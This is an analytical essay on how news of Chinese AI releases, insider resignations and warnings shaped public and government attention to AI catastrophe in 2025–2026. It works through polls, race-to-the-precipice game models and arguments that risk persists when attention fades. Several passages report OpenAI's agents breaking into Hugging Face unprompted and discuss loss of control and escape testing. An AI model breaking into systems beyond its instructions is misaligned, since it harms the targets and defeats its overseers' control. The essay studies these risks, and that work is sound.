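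Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied to the resignation the next day. He wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance of that happening in the next ten years at over 10%. He thought Anthropic was doing what it could but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. His reply was more surprising than the resignation because he still worked at Anthropic and his job was to solve the problem. The public had previously heard such estimates from professors and people who had left the industry.

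On 9 September the Guardian ran an analysis of how seriously to take the warnings. By Saturday the 12th, Coxon had told the BBC that colleagues were "genuinely frightened" and that some had looked at buying rural property, and Vox had published an article headlined "The week the AI freakout went mainstream". Bode complained that the press was obsessed with doomsday and wanted journalists to write about the collapse of American regulators instead. His complaint is evidence of how much they were writing about AI.

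Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on the same Saturday. The title echoed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation, and he committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators regardless of what others did. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would match that commitment. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay. In 2023, company heads had signed a warning about extinction, but that statement did not ask any of them to slow down. The phrase "pacing the frontier" spread widely enough that by 1 December Thorbecke, the Bloomberg columnist, was calling it jargon that she hated.

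SmarterArticles concludes that despite all this "nothing happened", because the public did not mobilise. Its main evidence is that only about 300 people joined a London protest that was then the largest on AI safety, and that AI was missing from Gallup's list of national worries. But the protest took place in February and Gallup's survey in March, so although they show how little people had done about their fears by the spring, they can't show whether September changed anything.

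### The two periods side by side

| | January 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's apparent gain | DeepSeek R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 at a small fraction of the price | Kimi K3 ranked third on a leading index, at about half the price of OpenAI's best model |
| Accidents at the same time | None of comparable prominence | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Who gave the warnings | Mainly outside scientists, in the first International AI Safety Report | A former and a serving employee of Anthropic, then its chief executive |
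| What company leaders said | DeepSeek was a wake-up call for America (Alexandr Wang of Scale AI) | Banning open models would hurt American firms (July); the industry should control its pace (September) |
| State of opinion | Concern about extinction flat: 36% before the shock, 37% after | Unprompted mentions of AI as a possible cause of extinction up from 24% in December to 34% in August |
| American government's response | A new AI action plan, ordered before the alarm and published as "Winning the Race" | A voluntary accord with companies; a dialogue and an incident channel with China |

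The opinion figures measure concern in one column and salience in the other because no pollster asked the same question close to both shocks. The July entry for company leaders refers to another open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which Nvidia and a large group of technology firms, including most American AI developers, signed eight days after K3 came out. According to Taboga, they warned that a blanket ban on Chinese models would deny Western firms cheap AI and weaken competition. A Chinese success in January 2025 had prompted talk of a national emergency, but eighteen months later many of the companies competing with K3 were arguing against shutting such models out.

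### Four possible explanations

If the break-in caused the rise in concern, the rise should have begun before Coxon resigned. The Observatory's August survey came before his resignation, so September's warnings can't explain its 34% result. The break-in might explain it, but so might anything else that happened after the previous survey in December 2025. Other evidence counts against the break-in. Quinnipiac's broad question about harm and benefit in daily life got almost the same answers in September as in March. Commenting on the September poll, the computer scientist Brian O'Neill said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to hurt others than about AI threatening humans. An attack by agents that nobody had ordered to attack should have shifted worry toward AI itself.

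The timing fits insiders' testimony as an explanation, since the September polls followed it within days. SmarterArticles says that the week "did move the numbers", and cites Politico's finding that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But Politico published no earlier results for comparison. The closest available is a Yahoo/YouGov poll from October 2025, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. People can see a moderate risk of something without thinking it likely, so Politico's higher figure doesn't show that concern rose. Only about half of Politico's respondents thought the AI leaders sincerely believed their own warnings, and similar warnings from famous scientists and company heads in 2023 had no clear effect on American survey results.

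A third possibility is that people had got used to Chinese success. 象先志 counts K3 as the third shock from Chinese AI, after DeepSeek and Manus, an agent that carries out tasks for its users. In Pew's survey of June 2026, a month before K3, more than a third of Americans already believed that China was ahead, so the new model was hardly news to them. This could explain why K3 drew so little attention away from danger, but not why concern rose, because a shock that nobody notices doesn't change opinion.

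Faster AI progress could explain the rise in concern. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes Claude Mythos, which Anthropic built earlier in 2026, as the first model to raise serious national security concerns. If progress was the cause, concern should have started rising gradually before the summer. The Observatory's figures are consistent with that, but Pew's, which cover AI in general, stayed level until June. Progress is also hard to separate from the other possible causes, because weaker agents could not have broken into Hugging Face and Coxon resigned over where better models were leading. Progress may also have shortened the K3 story, since within days Anthropic released a model that overtook K3.

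All four factors were weak or absent in January 2025 and present in the summer of 2026. Any one of them, or any combination, could have made the difference, and two cases are too few to tell which. Surveys that asked the same question every few weeks would help separate the factors if they covered a month with a serious accident but no insider speaking out, or a month with a resignation but no accident.

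### The race argument in government

President Donald Trump did not share the public's concern. On 11 September, a reporter in Dallas asked him whether he had concerns about extinction. He said that he had none, and that his concern was what would happen "if we don't win AI", which reframed the danger as losing a competition. Two days later he blamed "very negative forces" for the warnings, and he later called fears of extinction a hoax. On 26 September, as the Associated Press reported, he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

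He had some political reason for this. In late September, 53% of Democrats thought the risks of AI were very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The strongest proposal in Congress came from the left, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced models, with penalties based on those for illegal nuclear weapons work.

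The administration did make some concessions. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The Associated Press described the arrangement as self-policing, and no court can enforce it. Anthropic had already withdrawn a promise of this kind in February, its pledge to pause. An accord signed at the height of public concern could have bound the companies for years, but they can abandon this one when it becomes inconvenient.

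Trump and Xi Jinping had also agreed in Washington on 25 September to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The channel reflected both rivalry and concern about danger, since neither government would need it if it trusted the other. But Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

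The agreement also made word counts a less reliable measure of policy attention. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had settled on "super intelligence". But the two governments' statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes together, use different terms. The American one announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese one an "AI Dialogue". American officials now use "super intelligence" for any AI, including a customer-service chatbot. A search for the term in federal documents would therefore show a sudden surge that looked like interest in AI far beyond human ability but was mostly a change of vocabulary.

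### Early December 2026

Assessments of China's position in AI differed in late 2026. On 9 October the state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the gap between the best Chinese and American models at about 3%, the lowest on record. On 27 November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the gap could reach nine months because of American export controls and a crackdown on distillation from American models. A day later Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argued that the United States has three leading developers while China has dozens, any of which might produce the next surprise.

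These reports conflict less than they seem to. If, hypothetically, the best scores rise by 6% a year, a 3% gap equals a six-month lag, which is close to ChinaTalk's estimate. Writers can therefore quote the percentage to alarm readers about China or the months to reassure them. Even a longer lag might not stop people from making the race argument. 80,000 Hours recounts that David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" and that every month therefore counted. If Ahmed's fears for Chinese developers come true, they will be nine months behind, which is still within the range that Sacks found alarming.

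Some Chinese developers had meanwhile begun to take more visible precautions. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. In the autumn, Tencent published an 81-page report on a new model that included outside tests for the most serious risks. DeepSeek paid a third party to check whether one of its models could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of a successor to K3. In September, Beijing added loss of control to the list of risks in a policy document. Publishing a report is much easier than delaying a model, but these steps weaken the claim that China would not be cautious even if America were.

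The talks between the two governments produced less. Before they began, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese account of the meeting had one line on AI, about preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without saying what they were. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. But in the words Thorbecke quotes, Bessent ruled out autonomous AI only for "major military actions". At the same summit Trump told other leaders that AI had some "bad elements" that needed careful management, then promised to oppose "anything to control or stifle" it, according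 to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

November was also full of other news. On the 5th, two days after the midterm elections, METR published a report concluding that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks inside the company, though Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the report the most influential new evidence behind that month's warnings and notes that it came out while the elections dominated the news. Dossier's *The Midterms and AI’s Credibility Problem* argues that AI itself was not the focal point of those elections.

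Then Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Nvidia had said it had no reason to believe any secrets were compromised. The market fell so far that Trump intervened to have Huang reinstated, according to the AI newsletter thezvi. Thorbecke thought safety could hardly compete with the scandal for attention. Much of the scandal's appeal had nothing to do with AI, so it drew attention away from warnings as an election would. But a story about China and American chips also reinforces the race frame. 80,000 Hours, which had just argued that the United States had room to slow down, added a note saying the scandal showed how badly China wanted those chips. Competitive news lost attention too, and the same issue of thezvi described two new OpenAI models as lost in everything else that was going on.

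It is hard to say whether attention to catastrophe had fallen by then. The warnings had become more extreme. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, who saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The magazine calls that view an outlier even among people who worry about AI. The tone of the warnings doesn't show how many people were listening, since warnings may become sharper because milder ones no longer get attention.

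Other signs suggest that people kept paying attention to AI risk. Dossier, which wanted AI executives to stop frightening people, complained that they were on prime-time television almost every week. Around the end of November, an attack apparently aided by AI forced Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, and Anthropic said it was delaying its next model to make it safer. Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI* cited both as evidence that companies and politicians had stopped treating the danger as imaginary. But nobody seems to have repeated September's survey questions since the elections. If the Huang scandal only displaced warnings about AI from the news, and it fades as fast as talk of DeepSeek did, most of the lost coverage should return by early January.

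## Whether the dangers remain when attention goes

If other news crowds out warnings about AI for a month, the models that prompted the warnings can still do everything they could do before. The argument that the danger persists starts from this fact and has three steps:

1. The chance of an AI catastrophe depends on what AI systems can do, how well safeguards work, and how exposed people are, for instance how many groups can get hold of a dangerous model.
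2. A change in the news alters none of these directly.
3. A fall in attention is therefore not, in itself, evidence that the risk has fallen.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, though nobody knows the real figure. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, even if the news moves on to other subjects. If public attention leads governments to require safeguards that halve the yearly chance from the sixth year, the ten-year chance falls to 1 − (0.99⁵ × 0.995⁵), or 7.3%. Attention can therefore change the risk, but a count of newspaper articles wouldn't show whether the yearly chance was 1% or 0.5%.

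| Invented scenario | Chance of catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|
| 1% a year throughout | 9.6% |
| Safeguards halve the yearly chance from year six | 7.3% |
| Lost attention delays those safeguards to year eight | 8.2% |
| The same delay, and hurried development doubles the chance in years one and two | 10.0% |

A shock that only distracts people adds about one percentage point to the total risk here. If developers also hurry for two years because they think they are losing, the total risk is higher than if nobody had introduced safeguards.

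The third step of the argument needs a qualification, because a loss of attention is sometimes evidence that a danger has passed, as when interest in a flood fades because the water has gone down. Falling attention is evidence of lower risk only if attention was more likely to fall if the risk had fallen too. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI has become less dangerous, and coverage was 1.5 times as likely to decline if it had. A decline should raise their estimate to about 27%. But if they know that coverage fell because Nvidia's shares crashed, the estimate should stay at 20%.

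Dramatic stories also get more attention. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to have drawn far less coverage than Jacob Coxon's resignation in September, although the attack was an actual incident and the resignation mainly conveyed an opinion.

Rendall and colleagues use nuclear weapons as an example of a danger that people have got used to. They argue that decades without a nuclear war have led governments to behave as if deterrence will work forever, when it is almost certain to fail eventually. A constant 1% chance of failure each year would mean a 63% chance over a century, but eventual failure is almost certain only if the yearly chance doesn't shrink towards zero. They also see one advantage in neglect, which is that officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it.

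### How news of a rival can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known model of how a race could make developers less careful. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

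A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's choice of s depends on what it knows. If two teams each know only their own capability, a team with capability x chooses s = x/(1 + e). If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead. In both cases s can't exceed 1.

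Take two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities somewhere between 0 and 1, and suppose the leader's capability is 0.9.

| What the leader knows about its rival | Lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Unknown | 0.6 | 40% |
| The rival's capability is 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| The rival's capability is 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| The rival's capability is 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

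When both teams learn that the lead is only 0.1, the leader cuts its safety by two-thirds, from 0.6 to 0.2, because the rival would otherwise overtake it, although neither team has become more capable. If the leader stayed at 0.6, the rival could win with any safety level below 0.5. Going just below 0.5 would give the rival almost a 50% chance of success, worth nearly 0.5, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the rival. Once the leader drops to 0.2, the rival would have to go below 0.1 to win, which is worth no more to it than the 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 it gets from letting the leader win.

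News that the rival is far behind has the opposite effect, so information is not always dangerous. The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* claims that it always is, but the paper describes an exception that covers this example. Its formulas give an average chance of disaster, over all the capabilities the two teams could have, of 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both capabilities are public. With an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, disaster is less likely when each team knows only its own capability (33%) than when both are public (42%).

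But a competitive news shock corresponds to the second row of the table rather than the average, unless the leader already feared something worse.

Both teams lose from cutting safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for a team's expected payoff when capabilities are public. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, the payoff is 0.75 times the average level of safety. Average safety is 58% in the example above, so each team can expect 0.44. With full safety, each could expect 0.75, so both would gain from an agreement if each could trust the other to keep it.

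### What later models change

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. In their model, a state ahead by k wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state ahead by 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1 and 99% if m is 50.

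They found that public information leads states to compete less when it shows they are far apart, but to cut safety drastically when it shows they are close. The first effect is stronger unless small leads decide the race, so public information is usually safer than private information. If Chinese developers can make up much of an American lead by learning from American models, as ChinaTalk estimates, small leads may not decide the AI race. A shock like DeepSeek's would then do less harm than the table suggests.

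Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe a historical race that better information might have prevented. American officials didn't know how much progress Germany had made toward an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the American bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up, so a smaller gap is more dangerous. If they are bitter enemies, a larger gap is more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary. A Chinese advance could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how hostile China and its rival are.

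In other models, a company's beliefs about its rival's intentions matter more than its knowledge of the rival's abilities. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms decide when to stop developing a technology that could end in disaster for both. Both continue as long as further development would raise profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster. If another year would add 10% to profits, they continue when the chance of disaster is 4%, but at 15% each would rather stop, provided the other stops too.

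In the model, two competing firms stop before the danger passes a certain level if each sees at once when the other stops and both know that the other is rational. They may race until disaster if that news takes long enough to reach them, or if each suspects that the other would never stop, however great the danger. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Getting the news faster doesn't always help, because each firm may then wait for the other to stop first.

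Describing AI development as a race reduces this kind of trust. A politician who says that China will never slow down gives American companies a reason not to slow down either, even in a month without a new Chinese model. Rendall and colleagues see little sign in China's public statements or behaviour that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they share Werner's worry that American talk of a race could push it to try.

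Keeping progress secret doesn't solve the problem. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) builds a model around the lag between what companies have developed and what they have released. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) suggests that a front-runner confident of winning may be more inclined to race. If so, a shock that weakened American confidence in winning could make a moratorium more attractive.

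Of these studies, only the experiment described in the first section tests these ideas on people, and it gives them limited support. Fernández Domingos and Han's estimates imply that when both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further ahead played more safely. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those who were further ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often.

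Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for speed in 2024. The formula s = Δ/e also supports part of that case, since a larger lead makes the leader safer. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration shows little sign of wanting to use a lead to improve safety. China might also go to war to prevent an American monopoly, and the monopoly could help a dictator inside the United States.

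Both rivals can become less hostile, although only one can have a larger lead. In the formula, halving enmity doubles the leader's safety, up to the maximum of 1. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research. They cite the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want its enemy to lose control of them.

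### Models that anyone can download

DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model, and Moonshot promised to do the same with Kimi K3. Such a release changes one of the three things the risk depends on, because it lets more people use the model as they like. The news coverage doesn't cause that increase, but it comes at the same time and draws attention to who is winning.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can no longer do any of this, and anyone with a copy can train the model further to remove its safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group able to run a dangerous model has a 0.01% chance a year of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 1% a year with 100 such groups and 9.5% with 1,000. Almost every group is harmless,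 but the least careful one can determine the outcome, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

This problem could also arise without open weights. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If they are right, keeping weights private would only delay the problem.

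Open-weight models help defenders too. A hospital can use one to look for flaws in its software without sending confidential data to another company. Researchers outside the large companies can study a model's internal workings, repeat its developer's safety tests and try out new safeguards, whereas with a closed model they can do only what its owner allows.

Which effect is larger probably depends on the danger. If attackers can use a model to find a flaw in software, defenders can use the same model to find and repair it, though a small organisation may take months to install the repair. Engineered pathogens are harder to defend against, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than software. A new model that is no better at biology than those already available hardly increases the risk. R1 has been public for almost two years without causing a catastrophe, but that is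 weak evidence about much more capable successors.

### The fear of an "AI safety winter"

AI researchers call the periods when disappointed funders abandoned their field "AI winters". After the Paris summit in February 2025, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet adapted the phrase in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. They thought governments were losing interest at the wrong time, because AI was advancing quickly, its developers were warning of misuse and accidents, and research suggested nobody could reliably control it. They also expected a new investment race to increase the risks, and pointed to Stargate, France's investment plans and $137 billion from the Bank of China.

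Campos and Touzet apply the persistence argument to a real case. They rightly judge the danger by what was happening to AI systems and investment rather than by how much politicians talked about it. The investment plans are weaker evidence than the rest, because they were announcements and covered much more than the most dangerous models.

They proposed splitting future summits into two tracks, one on the risks of the most advanced AI and one on its benefits. If that failed, they wanted a new forum modeled on a 1955 conference in Geneva, where governments shared technical knowledge about civilian nuclear power. That conference helped create a lasting international forum on nuclear matters during the Cold War. They also hoped Britain and the European Union would work together on managing AI risks.

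The setback for AI safety was less severe in law than it had seemed at the Paris summit, since the EU, California and New York introduced new rules. But Campos and Touzet were mainly concerned with international cooperation, and safety was still a minor theme at the next summit, in New Delhi.

### When losing interest is reasonable

The argument that the danger remains when attention fades doesn't show that the danger was large to begin with. If the chance of catastrophe was one in a million, it stays at one in a million when people stop talking about it, and they may have been right to stop.

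Failed predictions are one good reason to worry less, though a few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence. Suppose someone thinks the annual chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. After three years without one, they should give the 10% estimate a probability of about 42%. If the higher estimate were 1% instead, its probability would fall only from 50% to 49%. Predictions about what happens on the way to a catastrophe are more informative because they can fail sooner. Some of the calm in 2024 was justified on these grounds, since AI agents were still unreliable, but by July 2026 they were reliable enough to break into Hugging Face.

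The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the case that AI will cause human extinction was always weak. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers they needn't worry about extinction by 2030. He expects superintelligent machines eventually, but he has never seen a sophisticated account of how such machines, even if they sought power, would kill every human. In his view, the people who warn of this know little about how wars work.

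Marcus takes the dangers of AI seriously. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that in October Marcus expected AI to lead to deaths and thought the companies' promises to police themselves were not enough. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes him as finding Coxon's account of the thinking inside AI companies "disconcerting (and plausible)", though he disagreed about the timing. His objection also applies mainly to extinction, because arguing that AI could kill a tenth of humanity doesn't require explaining how it could kill the last survivors.

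Other critics object to putting numbers on the danger. In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Michael Vermeer, a security researcher at RAND, calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because each rests on assumptions that nobody can test. That is a fair objection to treating the 1% in the example above as an estimate, but it also applies to confidently low numbers. Vermeer and his colleagues studied extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that anyone attempting it would face large obstacles, but they could not rule it out. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

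Another possibility is that attention was abnormally high in 2023 and later returned to normal. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) defends the decline on roughly these grounds. He thinks talk of extinction embarrassed politicians in 2023, but they were afraid to dismiss it, so they adopted "AI safety" as a vague term that would satisfy everyone. In his view, the Paris summit let them drop a distraction and concentrate on real dangers.

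The dangers MacCarthy considers real include chemical and biological weapons made by non-experts, and he wants governments to keep testing models for that risk. So he supports attention to misuse but opposes it for loss of control, though both are catastrophic risks. He also exaggerates how one-sided the earlier summits were, since Seoul's agenda was already broader. His division was easier to defend in February 2025 than after the Hugging Face attack, which was a failure of control outside the laboratory. The attack doesn't make extinction likely, but it makes loss of control harder to dismiss as speculation.

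The polls don't fit well with the idea that public alarm about AI was a single anomaly. Unprompted mentions of AI as a possible cause of extinction kept rising after 2023, and a second wave of alarm arrived in 2026. Two waves in under four years might both be overreactions, but the second can't be a leftover from the first.

### Warnings as advertising

Some critics think the warnings help sell AI. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a technology powerful enough to end civilisation sounds powerful enough to deal with office email, and that companies seeking enormous sums from investors benefit from that impression. Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, doubts that the industry can be trusted to say where its technology is going. Marcus also blames people outside the companies. He thinks a decade of talk about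 doom has mainly made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because investors respond to each warning with more money.

Serazio accepts that a warning can be both sincere and good advertising. Some warnings also come from people with less commercial interest in AI. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google by the time he called a chance of extinction above 10% within a decade "not unreasonable". The Los Angeles Times also mentions a leaked draft of Anthropic's share prospectus that warned of "existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly because investors can sue if they leave them out, so this warning is hard to explain as advertising alone. But it does not prove the danger is real, since companies' lawyers also list remote risks.

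If companies can raise attention when it suits them, attention is an even poorer measure of risk. This supports the first half of the persistence argument, but it weakens the hope that more attention will produce better safeguards, because attention a company creates may go towards rules the company wants.

Philip Ball, writing in Prospect, thinks critics should worry less about the probabilities and more about who sets the terms of the debate. He complains that interviewers treat people who build AI as the natural authorities on its dangers and pay much less attention to linguists, social scientists and other critics. He would rather discuss lost jobs, copied work, energy use and the industry's power. Ball quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science policy specialist, who fears that rules built around a "future fantasy" would neglect the technology people already have.

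His point about expertise is good, because knowing how to train a model doesn't qualify someone to predict a war or an epidemic. But Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public. It may still distract governments, as it seems to have done at Bletchley.

### Attention to hazards we already know

A person can believe that the warnings are sincere and that catastrophe is possible, and still think that talk of extinction directs attention to the wrong place. On this view, AI mostly makes existing weaknesses worse. It could help someone make a pathogen or attack the computer networks that hospitals and banks depend on, but societies were badly prepared for both before AI could help with either. Lloyd's of London, for example, does not insure against severe state-backed cyberattacks, because the losses could be more than insurers can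 pay. Better disease surveillance and more secure software would help whether the attacker was a person, a government or an AI system.

This approach, usually called resilience, also has a political advantage after a competitive news shock. Critics can object to a plan to delay a new model by saying that China will not wait. They can't easily say that about a stockpile of masks, because it doesn't slow American AI developers at all. Resilience measures should therefore be easier to keep after such news.

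But resilience can't replace control of the AI systems themselves. Defences work best against dangers that people can anticipate, and an AI system that is better than the defenders at finding weaknesses might find ones they missed. Some precautions have to come before release, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A government can pursue both resilience and control, and preparing for known hazards often costs little.

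Pandemic preparation is a good test of whether a danger remains when people neglect it. After the 2009 swine flu pandemic, at least 11 high-level panels and commissions recommended ways to prepare for the next one, but governments never carried out most of the recommendations. In 2019, a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. The group estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries.

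Preparing for a pandemic at $2 per person worldwide would have cost about $15 billion a year, while a pandemic that wiped out 5% of the world economy would have cost about $4.4 trillion at the time. Preparation would have paid for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such a pandemic by about a third of a percentage point, without counting the lives saved. Years of neglect had not made a pandemic less likely, and COVID-19 appeared within months of a warning about the risk.

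The aftermath of COVID-19 also suggests that public attention to a danger does not reliably lead to safeguards. The pandemic held the world's attention more completely than AI ever has, yet governments later funded only a fraction of the preparation that experts recommended. Voters seem to reward politicians more for providing relief during a disaster than for preventing one. An AI accident might therefore produce a year of alarm and emergency spending without much lasting protection.

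The comparison with COVID-19 can't show that an AI catastrophe is likely. Pandemics had happened many times before 2019, so experts could estimate how often to expect them, but there has never been an AI catastrophe. COVID-19 is also a selective example, because people remember the neglected warnings that came true. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came.

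News coverage can change how dangerous AI is, because developers can take more risks when they think they are losing to competitors and fewer when the public is watching. The infectiousness of the virus behind COVID-19 didn't depend on news coverage, so the history of pandemics can't show how large either effect would be.
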